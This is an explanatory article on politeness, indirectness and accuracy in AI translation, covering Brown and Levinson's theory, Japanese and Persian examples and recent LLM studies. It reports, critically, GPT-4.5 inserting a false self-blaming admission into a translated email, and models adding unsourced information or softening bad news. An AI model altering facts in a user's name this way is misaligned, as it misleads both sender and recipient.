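# Politeness, indirectness and literal accuracy in AI translation of sensitive communication

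## What a translation can keep and what it can lose

Machine translation uses software to turn text or speech in one language into another. For most of its history, its developers focused on content, such as names, numbers and who did what to whom. Human translators have always had to consider manners too. A ministry's reply to a foreign government, a doctor's bad news and a supplier's answer to a demand for lower prices all carry social meaning as well as facts. Wording that is tactful in one language can be cold, servile or misleading in another. Linguists call this side of language pragmatics, which covers what people mean and do with their sentences in a particular setting.

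An AI translator has three broad options for such wording. It can give a close rendering, which keeps the original's wording and directness as far as the target language allows. It can make a silent adaptation, which changes the wording to suit the recipient's conventions without telling either party. It can also add a flag telling the sender, the recipient or both that the social meaning is uncertain or has changed.

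### Content, act and tone

"Could you do the dishes?" is grammatically a question about someone's abilities, but in a kitchen after dinner it is a fairly courteous request. Linguists use the term speech act for what someone does by saying something, such as requesting, refusing, apologising or promising. The classic account is the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A translator can keep the content of the dishes question but lose the request, as in "Are you able to wash dishes?", or keep the request but lose the courtesy, as in "Wash the dishes."

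A translation has two standards to meet. Literal accuracy means that it states the same facts, names, quantities and conditions as the original. Pragmatic fidelity means that it does what the original does, with the same force and a comparable social tone. A change in force, politeness, directness or certainty is a pragmatic shift, whether or not the facts also change.

The two standards are hard to keep apart for hedges, words such as "perhaps" or "might" that soften a statement, mark real uncertainty, or do both. Gundling (1999), in *Communicating with Japanese in Business*, a booklet from Japan's external trade organisation, JETRO, describes a Western marketing manager who was confused when colleagues said things like "Maybe I think it is good." According to Gundling, a Japanese speaker who talks this way may hold the opinion quite strongly and use "maybe" to avoid disturbing the agreement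 in the room. Keeping the word in translation makes a confident person sound unsure, but a translator who routinely deletes such words will sooner or later remove a real doubt and change the factual content of the message.

### Face, and the weight of a request

Linguists usually explain why people soften their requests in terms of face, a term that the sociologist Erving Goffman brought into the social sciences. Face is the public self-image that people try to protect, for themselves and for each other, in conversation. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) built on it what became the most influential theory in the field. *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi's critical review of that theory and its rivals, explains that face consists of positive face, the want for other people's approval, and negative face, the want to act without interference.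 A face-threatening act is a speech act that puts either at risk. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, while a request threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses the hearer to do something.

A speaker who has something face-threatening to say can choose how directly to say it. *Social interaction and face*, from the British teaching site eLanguages, gives the example of someone who reaches a bus stop and finds they have no money. The blunt version is "Give me some money!" A friendlier one appeals to solidarity ("Be a pal"), and a more deferential one apologises for the trouble and asks whether the speaker "could possibly borrow" some until tomorrow. The person can also hint, "Oh no, I'm out of cash," or say nothing and walk home.

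The hint is an example of indirectness, which means leaving the listener to infer the point. Its vagueness protects both people, because the speaker can deny having asked and the listener can sympathise about the money without having to refuse. A translator who turns the hint into "Please lend me some money" conveys the request accurately but removes that protection.

How far up the ladder should a speaker go? Brown and Levinson's answer is a sum:

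W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

W is the weight of the face-threatening act, and speakers word the act more carefully as W increases. S is the speaker and H is the hearer. D is the social distance between them, which is the same in both directions. P is the hearer's power over the speaker. *Reconsidering power and distance* (Spencer-Oatey, 1996) quotes the original definition of P as the degree to which the hearer can impose "his own plans and his own self-evaluation (face)" at the speaker's expense. R is how large the imposition is considered to be in the culture in question.

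Suppose the stranded passenger needs three pounds, and each term is scored from 1 to 5 (the scores are invented, since the theory has no units). If the hearer is the passenger's sister, D, P and R are all 1 and the weight is 3, so "Give me some money" will probably do. If the hearer is a head of department whom the passenger has met once, D and P might each be 4. The imposition is still 1, but the weight is now 9, so the passenger says "I'm sorry to trouble you". If the passenger asks the sister for three thousand pounds instead, D and P are still 1 but R is 5, which raises the weight to 7, and the passenger apologises to her too.

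The politeness of a request reflects the combined effect of the hearer's power, the social distance between speaker and hearer, and the size of the request. In many languages the translator has to know these factors separately, but the wording may show only their combined effect. Somebody who reads only "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money" can tell that the request is a big one for the speaker to make, but not whether the hearer is powerful, distant, or a sister being asked for an enormous loan.

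The formula has a mixed record as a description of real behaviour. Matsumoto-Gray (2009) tested it in a master's thesis, *Politeness in Increasing Degrees of Imposition*, by asking people increasingly intrusive questions about a protest by the mayor of Salt Lake City against President Bush. Politeness generally rose with imposition, as the theory predicts, but the other social factors, including distance and power, gave varied and surprising results. Part of the difficulty may be that researchers measure these factors differently. Spencer-Oatey reviewed the published studies and found "distance" used for anything from frequency of contact to mutual liking, with some researchers using "high" distance for strangers and others for intimates. The formula is still a useful list of what a translator would want to know, but it would be a mistake to program an AI translator to calculate politeness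 from it.

### What the source text leaves open

A more basic objection came from scholars of Japanese. Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a strategy that a speaker chooses to reach a goal without unacceptable social harm. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports the counter-argument of Sachiko Ide, Yoshiko Matsumoto and others that much Japanese politeness is closer to an obligation. Speakers must acknowledge everyone's social position, whatever they themselves want. Matsumoto's example is the sentence "Today is Saturday", which makes no request and threatens nobody's face. Yet a Japanese speaker must end it with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*. These endings belong to the honorifics, word forms that encode respect or rank. Each implies a different relationship with the listener, and none is neutral.

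Korean verb endings show how polite or formal a speaker is being toward the listener. English has no equivalent, so a translator working from English has to find that information elsewhere or guess. German poses a smaller version of the problem, since English "you" can become the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie*. A source language that marks the difference may still not tell the translator which form to use. Swedish and French both have a familiar and a polite "you", but Swedes use the familiar form much more widely, so copying a Swede's choice into French can be rude.

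Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, tested how an English-to-German system chooses between polite and informal forms when it has to guess. They trained the system on film subtitles and had it translate 2,000 English subtitle sentences containing "you". With no instruction about politeness, it produced 1,471 informal translations and 351 polite ones; the rest used neither form. The human translations of the same sentences included 1,047 informal and 524 polite ones. The system therefore used the informal form about four times as often as the polite one, compared with about twice as often in the human translations, which exaggerated the preference for informal forms in its training data.

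During training, they added a marker to some of the English sentences to show whether the German translation was polite or informal. Users could then add the marker by hand to choose the form they wanted. With the polite marker, 1,728 of the 2,000 translations were polite and 64 were informal. The translation of "Give me the telephone!" changed from *Gib mir das Telefon!* to *Geben Sie mir das Telefon!* The system occasionally overrode the marker when the English wording strongly suggested a different form. For example, it translated "You foolish boy" with the familiar form whichever marker the user chose. When the marker matched the human translator's choice for each sentence, the system's score for overlap with the human translations rose from 20.7 to 23.9, a large gain from controlling one small feature of grammar.

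The translation company SYSTRAN soon built the same device into its English-to-Korean engine. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) reported a small preliminary test in which the engine produced the right level of politeness in 30 of 44 sentences in formal mode and 35 of 44 in informal mode. In the same test, only 43 of 50 sentences kept exactly the same meaning when the politeness setting changed.

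The techniques have since moved on, but the source text can still lack information the translation needs, a gap that the software never caused. Sennrich and colleagues noted that, depending on the language pair, a translator must specify things that nobody can predict from the source text, and their method leaves it to the user to say which form is right. A tag of this kind also controls only register, the level of formality, and doesn't distinguish a refusal from a promise.

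### Three ways to translate "kentō shimasu"

At the end of a sales meeting, the Japanese side says *kentō shimasu*. The verb means "to consider" or "to examine", and the usual English translation is "We will consider it". Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, but English needs one, so the translator has to choose between "I" and "we", which determines whether the speaker alone or the company is promising to consider it.

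Much advice for foreigners treats a Japanese promise to consider a proposal as a no. Cultural Atlas' *Japanese Culture* describes it as something a person may say with no intention of considering the proposal. The magazine Hiragana Times describes a foreign salesman whose contact calls the product wonderful and promises to consider it with his colleagues. The salesman leaves pleased, but in many such cases the contact never calls.

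Gundling is more careful, saying that "We will consider it" is *sometimes* a tactful way to end a discussion, and that the listener may take it as a no if nothing follows. A reply that mentions a date or a specific next step suggests that it isn't a no. The booklet's appendix of business idioms lists *kentō suru*, the plain form of the verb, under ways to postpone a conclusion, not under indirect ways to say no. Some postponed decisions are eventually made, as when a Westerner in one of Gundling's examples sent a book proposal to a Japanese publisher, where it gathered support from one person after another. After two years, he had given up on it when the publisher rang to ask for the finished manuscript within a few months.

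CARLA's *Exercise 7*, from the University of Minnesota's language centre, cites a 1990 questionnaire study of a related phrase, *kangaete oku* ("I'll think about it"). About 50 to 60 per cent of Japanese respondents would expect a positive answer to follow if the speaker was someone close to them, compared with 30 per cent if the speaker was more distant. These figures are old and measure expectations about a different phrase, so they give no error rate for *kentō shimasu*. They do suggest that native speakers interpret this kind of reply partly through their relationship with the speaker (D in the formula), which the words don't express.

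A system that must put something on the American buyer's screen could do any of the following.

| Output | If the speaker meant no | If the company really is considering it |
|---|---|---|
| Close rendering: "We will consider it." | The buyer may wait for an answer that never comes | The buyer understands correctly |
| Silent adaptation: "That will be difficult." | The buyer probably gets the message | The buyer may drop a live proposal, and neither side knows why |
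| Close rendering with a flag: "We will consider it", plus a note that the phrase is often, but not always, a polite refusal | The buyer knows to look for a date or a next step | The buyer may become more suspicious than necessary, but has the speaker's words |

The silent adaptation also replaces a postponement with something closer to a refusal. A Japanese speaker who wanted to say that something would be difficult could have said *chotto muzukashii desu ne*, "it is a little difficult". CARLA lists this phrase as an indirect refusal but notes that it can be just a comment. The buyer may not even hear a refusal, since an English speaker can take "that will be difficult" as an invitation to help.

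The flag also has a drawback. Someone who says *kentō shimasu* to mean no has chosen it so that nobody has to say no aloud, and the note makes the refusal explicit. The system could instead tell the Japanese author, before the message goes out, that an English reader may take the phrase as a promise to decide, and let the author keep or change it. This works for email, but there may not be time for it in a live meeting.

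A better translator would not solve the problem. *japanese communicative ambiguity when does yes mean yes*, an article from the consultancy Japan Intercultural, points out that Japanese speakers often prefer to leave a position vague so that they can adapt as a consensus forms, and that their meaning is often unclear to other Japanese people too. If the speaker has not decided yet, there is no hidden yes or no for a system to detect, and "We will consider it" is about the best English translation available.

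### Faithful to the effect or faithful to the manner

If the speaker did mean no, however, pragmatic fidelity has two competing aims. A translation can try to produce the effect the speaker wanted, so that the buyer understands the deal is off without losing face, or it can preserve the speaker's polite, noncommittal manner. The first helps a buyer who is wondering whether to book another flight to Osaka, while a lawyer needs the second to establish, a year later, whether the company ever rejected the offer.

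Two well-known theories in translation studies give translators good reason to depart from the wording of the original. Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked with Bible translators, argued that a translation should affect its readers much as the original affected its own, an approach known as functional equivalence. The German scholar Hans Vermeer set out skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "purpose", in the late 1970s. It holds that a translation's purpose in its new setting should decide how the translator works. Skopos theory can also require a close rendering, hesitations included, if the purpose is to give a tribunal a record of how a witness spoke.

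A lot depends on who states the purpose of a translation. Professionals work from a translation brief, which gives them instructions and context about the purpose, speakers and audience. If the brief lacks detail, they can ask questions, though professional codes govern how far an interpreter may go in explaining one side to the other.

Translation software differs considerably in how much of a brief it can use. The classic dedicated system learns from pairs of matching sentences and translates one sentence at a time. It can't take into account that the writer is a trainee or that the last three emails were angry, unless somebody builds in a marker like the one for *Sie*. Researchers have worked for years on feeding such systems the surrounding text, but the title of *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) suggests that translating sentence by sentence was still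 the norm at that date. A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, can use the whole correspondence along with plain-language instructions, such as that the writer is junior, the reader is a client, and any refusal should stay as indirect as it is. It can also attach a note or ask a question. The distinction has blurred as translation services have come to run on language models. But a user who pastes in one line and types "translate" gives the model no more context than the older systems had, which is why some experiments add the missing context to the prompt.

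Language models also have politeness habits that could change the tone of a translation. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to give feedback on things like a piano performance. Human judges preferred the models' replies in 66 per cent of comparisons. But the models used hedging and distant language even where people would have been warm, and in a multiple-choice version of the task, models sometimes still softened bad news when told simply to be informative. These models are well behind those on sale at the end of 2026, and the study tested feedback in English, not translation. A translator with the same habits would make a friendly message a little colder and a blunt warning a little weaker, and nobody would detect the change by checking only names, dates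 and figures.

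## Office emails translated from English into Japanese

Office email is useful for studying pragmatic shifts because the facts are often simple and the relationships are delicate. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) uses five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor, written by American employees of a large technology company. The writer requests a deadline extension in one email, and in the others declines a work event outside office hours, disagrees with an unrealistic timeline, apologises for sending incorrect data, and thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal. Even the thank-you email involves face, because it acknowledges a debt.

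GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, translated each email into Japanese under three different prompts:

- The plain prompt was a single sentence asking for a translation into Japanese.
- The audience prompt cast the model as an experienced bilingual translator, told it that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone.
- The etiquette prompt added a paragraph on Japanese business manners, covering job titles, set opening and closing phrases, honorifics and the avoidance of direct refusals. It told the model that people of lower status show humility and "apologize more frequently when imposing on superiors", and invited it to include humble phrases where suitable.

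These are translation briefs of increasing length. None of them told the model to leave the facts alone or to add nothing.

A Japanese reader may well judge the sender of an email by its wording. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026), 1,536 native speakers each read one email, either written by a learner of Japanese or rewritten by a native speaker from a learner's email. The emails included refusals and requests for more time. On a five-point scale, raters scored the learners 0.57 points lower than the native writers for qualities such as competence, 0.49 lower for qualities such as approachability, and 1.11 lower for fluency. Learners make mistakes that GPT-4.5 doesn't, so these figures can't be applied to machine translation. But they suggest that wording alone can lower a reader's opinion of the sender, which is a reason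 to want more than a close translation.

### What the prompts changed

To compare the versions, the lead author and a Japanese research assistant marked up every email for formality, directness and mitigation, using a scheme by the linguists Juliane House and Dániel Kádár. Formality depends mostly on how the writer addresses the reader and signs off. Directness covers whose viewpoint a sentence takes ("Could I borrow your notes?" or "Could you lend me your notes?") and how bluntly the writer states the point. Mitigation includes softeners such as "I was wondering if", intensifiers such as "terribly sorry", and supporting sentences that give a reason or apologise in advance.

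The counts below are totals for all five emails.

| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Etiquette prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles or roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrases from the speaker's viewpoint | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Apologies that preface the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
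| "I'm writing to request" and similar | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Statements of what the writer wants | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Forms of address changed most clearly. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the American first names and added the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama*, a little like writing to "Mr John". The audience prompt produced surnames, and the etiquette prompt produced job titles for the supervisor and full names in the signature. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese-English translation, reports more generally that systems translating into Japanese often sound too casual or misuse honorifics unless something explicitly controls the level of politeness.

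Phrases built around "I" almost disappeared under every prompt, as is normal in Japanese. The exception was the apology email under the two longer prompts, where the sender refers to themselves explicitly to accept full responsibility for the error. That seems right, since the sender did send the wrong data.

Intensifiers doubled under the longer prompts, mainly to strengthen apologies and thanks. Those prompts also removed thanks in advance, such as "Thank you very much for your understanding", which takes the supervisor's agreement for granted. Adding up the paper's categories gives 12 softeners in the English, 9 and 5 under the first two prompts, and 13 under the etiquette prompt. The Americans had already softened their emails with words like "I believe" and "unfortunately", and the etiquette version used more self-deprecation and honorific verb forms instead.

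Tenzer and colleagues had expected each prompt to produce more indirect emails than the last, but they found only small, inconsistent shifts, even with the etiquette prompt, which described Japanese business communication as often indirect. The evidence is thin, since no version has more than six coded expressions of directness, but the model seems to have added courtesy while keeping much the same message. That may be for the best, because an employee who declines an event wants the supervisor to know it, and a more thorough adaptation could have obscured the refusal, as *kentō shimasu* ("I will consider it") can.

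### Small gains in the ratings

Fifty native Japanese speakers, recruited online, read all 15 translations in random order. They used two scales from 1 to 7 to rate how well each email's politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and how willing they would be to go along with the email.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
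| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts scored higher than the plain one on appropriateness, by 0.20 points for the audience prompt and 0.31 for the etiquette prompt, and both differences were statistically significant. On willingness to comply, only the etiquette prompt scored significantly higher than the plain one, by 0.23 points. The etiquette prompt had an extra paragraph on Japanese manners, but it did not score significantly higher than the audience prompt on either measure.

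The difference of 0.31 points on a seven-point scale is a little over a third of the standard deviation of the scores, which was between 0.83 and 0.91. The reported effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.16, seems larger, but it leaves out the stable differences between generous and harsh raters. It shows that the preference was fairly consistent from person to person, but a consistent preference can still be small. Tenzer and colleagues call the audience versions "markedly" more appropriate, which is too strong a word for a difference of a fifth of a point.

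The plain translations also did reasonably well. They scored 5.52, well above the middle of the scale, even though they used first names. An American who simply asks a chatbot to translate an email like one of these five probably won't cause serious offense.

Willingness to comply is the harder measure to interpret. It makes sense for the deadline request, but it isn't clear what a supervisor would comply with in a thank-you note, and the average includes all five emails. Participants were also saying what they would do if they were supervisors. The recruiters selected people who spoke Japanese as a first language and had a good record in earlier online studies, but did not require experience managing staff.

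### An excuse becomes a confession

The deadline email shows what these averages can hide. In the English, the sender asks for two more days to finish a report because a dashboard is out of date. The sender has spoken to the colleague who owns the dashboard, and she has promised to have it updated within 24 hours. The sender apologises "for any inconvenience this may cause" and promises to learn more about the dashboard's update schedule.

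Under the etiquette prompt, GPT-4.5 added *watashi no kakunin busoku*, which Tenzer and colleagues translate as "my failure to check properly". They classify it as self-deprecation, a softener found in the Japanese versions but not the English ones. They say it makes the request that follows easier to accept by drawing attention to the writer's shortcomings, and they treat it as part of the shift toward Japanese norms.

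A Japanese supervisor might reasonably read the added phrase as good manners from a subordinate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States*, had 152 Japanese and American participants write an email asking a favour. More of the Japanese included an apology, and more of the Americans included thanks. In follow-up studies, Japanese participants thought apologies reduced some of the threat to face. Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies*, surveyed 40 Japanese and 38 American students, all women. The Japanese students reported an average of 11 apologies in the previous week, compared with 4.5 for the Americans, and were more willing to apologise for something a co-worker had done.

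The survey is less reassuring about guilt. Asked whether an apology means that the person is guilty, the Americans averaged 4.82 on a seven-point scale and the Japanese 4.05, where 4 is neutral. The Japanese students were close to neutral on average, which falls short of agreeing that apologies have nothing to do with blame. The question was also about apologies in general, whereas the English email already contained an apology and GPT-4.5 added that the sender's own mistake had caused the delay.

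"My failure to check properly" describes an event, so somebody could look into whether the sender checked the dashboard in time and find that the statement is false. Writers admit less with two other polite phrases in the study. The coding scheme's example of self-deprecation, *mijukumono desu ga* ("although I am still inexperienced"), is modest about the writer in general and doesn't explain why a report is late. In the translated disagreement email, the sender apologizes for troubling the reader (*otesū o okake itashimasu ga*), which admits only that the message is a nuisance.

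The sender's promise to learn the update schedule hints that they hadn't known it, and a suspicious supervisor could conclude that they should have looked sooner. GPT-4.5 may have built the phrase from that hint, but turning it into an outright admission changes both the facts and the force of the message. All the translations still give reasons for the request, so the supervisor presumably reads about the dashboard too, but the confession muddles the explanation.

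Suppose the late report costs the company a client, and a manager rereads the emails to find out why. The Japanese email, sent in the employee's name, contains an admission of carelessness, but the employee, who can't read Japanese, remembers blaming a dashboard. The admission is a conventional courtesy in Japanese. If an American colleague runs the email back through a translator, the English version won't show that, and its readers will be more inclined to treat an apology as an admission of guilt.

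The confession may not even help the sender much with the Japanese supervisor. Not checking properly is a failure of competence, and in a second study, Maddux and colleagues found that apologies for such failures were somewhat less effective at repairing trust among Japanese participants than among Americans.

The translation could have met Japanese standards of politeness by using the supervisor's surname and job title, honorific verbs and an apology for the trouble, while leaving the cause of the delay as the sender described it. But the etiquette prompt included advice about humility and frequent apologies and no instruction to protect the facts, so GPT-4.5 came close to doing what it was told. An obvious remedy is to add a line forbidding any admission, reason or promise that isn't in the original. Tenzer and colleagues didn't test such a line, so it is unknown how well GPT-4.5 would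 have followed it.

### Raters who never saw the English

The raters could not catch this problem because they saw each Japanese email without the English original. Their ratings therefore measure whether an email suits a subordinate writing to a boss, not whether it accurately translates what the subordinate wrote. An invented confession could even raise an email's score by making the writer sound properly humble. The published averages pool all five emails, so they don't show whether this happened.

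The study also covers only five emails, one model and one direction of translation, between two languages with plenty of training data. Tenzer and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect other models to behave similarly, though they didn't test any. They also didn't include a professional human translation for comparison, so it is unclear whether 5.83 is close to the best score these emails could get.

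Their advice to users also goes a little beyond the evidence. They suggest that one straightforward line of cultural context will noticeably improve a translation, but the audience prompt that scored the extra 0.20 points was several sentences long. It gave the model a professional role, described the relationship between writer and reader, asked for cultural sensitivity and specified a respectful tone. Any of these could have produced the gain.

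### A switch for cultural adaptation

Tenzer and colleagues recommend that translation tools offer cultural adaptation through a simple control, such as a "culture-aware" switch or a drop-down menu. They want these options to be "visible and selectable, rather than hidden defaults", in line with older guidance on interface design. They also propose richer profiles, such as a "Japanese workplace" profile that would ensure honorifics and indirect expressions and a "U.S. workplace" profile that would favour clarity and directness.

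This is a clear argument against silent adaptation, at least from the sender's point of view. But the switch wouldn't have caught "my failure to check properly". A sender who picks "Japanese workplace" has agreed to honorifics and a humbler tone, and can reasonably assume that the reasons for the delay will stay the same. The paper also advises users to review the tone of translations critically, which is difficult in a language they can't read. To help here, the switch would have to come with a list, in the sender's own language, of any added apologies, reasons or promises. Separate experiments address whether senders act on such warnings.

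A switch on the sender's screen doesn't help the supervisor who receives the email. If an American colleague's email arrives in humble Japanese, the supervisor can't tell whether the colleague chose to accept blame or the translation software added that.

### Other models and languages

*Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation* (Fong and Hayashi, March 2026) reports a less encouraging result for prompting. Fong and Hayashi used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to translate casual and business dialogues between Japanese and English. They started with a plain prompt, then tried adding instructions to keep the conversation coherent, to treat it as colloquial or business talk, and to suit a Japanese or North American audience.

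Adding instructions to the prompt raised the scores for casual dialogue translated from English into Japanese, but not for business dialogue, the case closest to the office emails. On COMET, a program that grades translations automatically, casual dialogue scored 0.727 with the plain prompt, 0.805 with the instructions on coherence and culture, and 0.776 with every instruction included. For business dialogue, the plain prompt scored best at 0.773, and both prompts that mentioned culture scored 0.736. The share of usable outputs also dropped, from 92 to 72 per cent.

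These scores are hard to interpret because Fong and Hayashi also found that COMET measures this kind of quality poorly. When they examined the highest-scoring dialogues by hand, only about half the lines were free of errors. One of their examples contains *onsha*, an honorific word for "your company". The plain prompt correctly produced "your company", but three of the longer prompts produced "our company", which wrongly implies that the speaker works there. COMET gave the correct line 0.910 and the wrong ones 0.909, 0.914 and 0.915.

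Fong and Hayashi also marked errors by hand using MQM-Chat, a checklist of error types for translated conversations. A single label, "Unnatural Style", covered most of the social and cultural problems, from stilted literal phrasing to repetitive ways of showing that one is listening. It accounted for 179 of the 390 errors they marked in the English-to-Japanese output. They concluded that both methods were inadequate for judging whether a dialogue suits its culture.

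The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than GPT-4.5, let alone the models on sale at the end of 2026, and the cultural instruction it received was a single sentence that didn't explain the etiquette. Fong and Hayashi call for tests with stronger models and several annotators. Their doubts about evaluation will probably remain relevant longer than their doubts about prompting, because a better model won't fix a scoring method that overlooks a translation that gets the company wrong.

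Elsewhere, fuller briefs have generally helped. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) report that the pass rate for difficult film and television dialogue in four other languages rose from 36.4 per cent with no context to 51.3 per cent with the fullest brief. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, Kayano and Sugawara (2025) used GPT-4o to translate 33 companies' statements of corporate philosophy from Japanese into English. Eighteen English speakers, who saw only the translations, preferred those made with a brief describing the purpose and audience to those made with a minimal prompt.

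Kayano and Sugawara also gave the Japanese originals to two bilingual experts, who counted errors. The brief's benefit was less certain on this measure. With the brief, one expert's weighted error score fell from 1.04 to 0.70, while the other's barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.29. A manual check found no serious accuracy errors, but the researchers warn that the model occasionally added information that wasn't in the source. A company writing to its investors has at least as much reason to worry about such additions as an employee writing to a boss.

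*Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on marketing emails translated from English into 15 languages, including Japanese. Five native speakers of each language compared the translations with the originals and scored them from 0 to 3 on how well they suited their audience and how faithful they were to the content. GPT-5 scored 2.38 for audience and 2.23 for content, and the other six models also scored higher for audience. The gap is modest, and raters may be stricter about content. The emails were also full of puns, idioms and holidays, and none were meant to placate a boss, so the results don't show whether a newer model would still add a confession that wasn't in the original.

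None of these studies repeats the office-email experiment. A repeat would need only a current model, the same five emails, and bilingual raters to check every added phrase against the English. It would also be worth showing the American senders a careful back-translation and asking whether they would still sign it.

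## Whether language models recognise polite refusals and insincere courtesy

The American office emails were meant more or less literally, so GPT-4.5 only had to find suitable Japanese for them. A sentence like *kentō shimasu* is harder because the translator first has to notice that it may not be meant literally. A system that misses a hidden meaning can't flag it, and will convey it only if both languages happen to use the same formula.

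Researchers have tested whether language models recognise taarof, the Iranian ritual of offers and refusals that people don't mean at face value, and Chinese mock politeness, which uses courteous words to deliver an insult. The tests measure understanding and response, not translation. In the taarof test, models reply to offers, invitations and compliments. In the Chinese tests, they mostly choose a label or an interpretation.

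### A free taxi ride

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) describes an Iranian taxi driver who ends a ride by saying "Be my guest this time." Literally, this is an offer of a free ride, but by convention it is a courtesy, and the passenger should insist on paying. A foreigner who answers "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and gets out is polite by their own standards but leaves without paying.

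A close English translation presents the ride as a gift and would pass a fact-check. Changing the phrase to "Please pay now" without telling the passenger gets the driver paid but makes a gracious person sound brusque. If the driver really did want to waive the fare, perhaps for a neighbour's son, it also demands money the driver didn't want. A flag works unusually well here because the system can explain that the phrase is often a courtesy and suggest offering to pay, which is a good reply whether or not the driver meant it.

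Counting the rounds of offer and refusal doesn't show what the driver meant, because genuine invitations also run over several turns (CARLA, drawing on research by Eslami). Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, found that the usual surface signs of a ritual refusal don't always distinguish it from a real one.

Refusals are riskier to interpret than the driver's offer. An Iranian guest who turns down food may be hungry and waiting for the host to ask again, but an English host who hears "No, thank you" may take the plate away. A system that changed the refusal to "Yes, please" would eventually accept food for a guest who was full. In one scenario from Gohari Sadr and colleagues, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee with a seafood allergy. Convention requires the employee not to mention the allergy at first, so no translator could infer it from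 a polite reply.

### The taarof benchmark

The benchmark has 450 short scenarios. Each gives a place, two roles, a line of speech and sometimes some background, and the model has to supply the next line. The researchers based the scenarios on academic and cultural references, used GPT-4 to produce variations, and had five native speakers review the results. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof and in the rest it would be out of place, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. For example, an employee should at first decline coffee offered by the boss, but a CEO should accept a traditional tea that an employee has brought to a meeting.

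GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, and its judgements matched human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 50. The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers are people with a family connection to the language.

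| Who replied | Correct when taarof was called for | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent of the replies did what an Iranian would expect.

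Writing the prompts in Persian closed much of the gap. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent on the scenarios that called for taarof, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 25. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to these three models. They could evidently handle taarof better than their English results suggested. This is mildly encouraging for translation from Persian, because the input is in Persian, though the model must still express the meaning in English.

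Examples and training also helped. On a held-out set of scenarios, 12 worked examples in the prompt raised Llama's score where taarof was called for from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent. Fine-tuning it on appropriate replies raised the score only slightly more, to 59.0 per cent. Training it on pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score. Its score where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

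These scores measure behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to understanding. A model might recognise the taxi driver's offer as a ritual and still answer as an English speaker would, because the conversation was in English. It might also respond appropriately for a bad reason. In a cinema scenario, the trained Llama insists on buying a friend's popcorn because "You're a guest in our home", and the researchers list this reply as a success.

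### Congratulations that carry an insult

Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, asked models to sort 100 Chinese dialogues into genuine politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. They define mock politeness as a kind of impoliteness in which polite wording clashes with the situation or with the rest of what the speaker says. In one dialogue, a speaker tells a friend who arrives late at a barbecue restaurant that it is an honour for the place that such a busy man has come. About 60 of the dialogues came from real sources such as television and interviews, and a language model wrote the rest.

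With basic instructions, six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored between 72 and 86 per cent. ByteDance's Doubao had the highest score, 91 per cent, when the instructions included definitions. With both definitions and examples, all six scored between 83 and 88 per cent. The test had only 100 dialogues, so a three-point gap is a difference of three dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Kimi, more closely. Kimi was good at spotting open rudeness, but without definitions it mistook mock politeness for sincere politeness at a rate of 8 to 10 per cent. This rate seems to be a share of all 100 dialogues. If so, Kimi misread a much larger share of the mock-polite ones.

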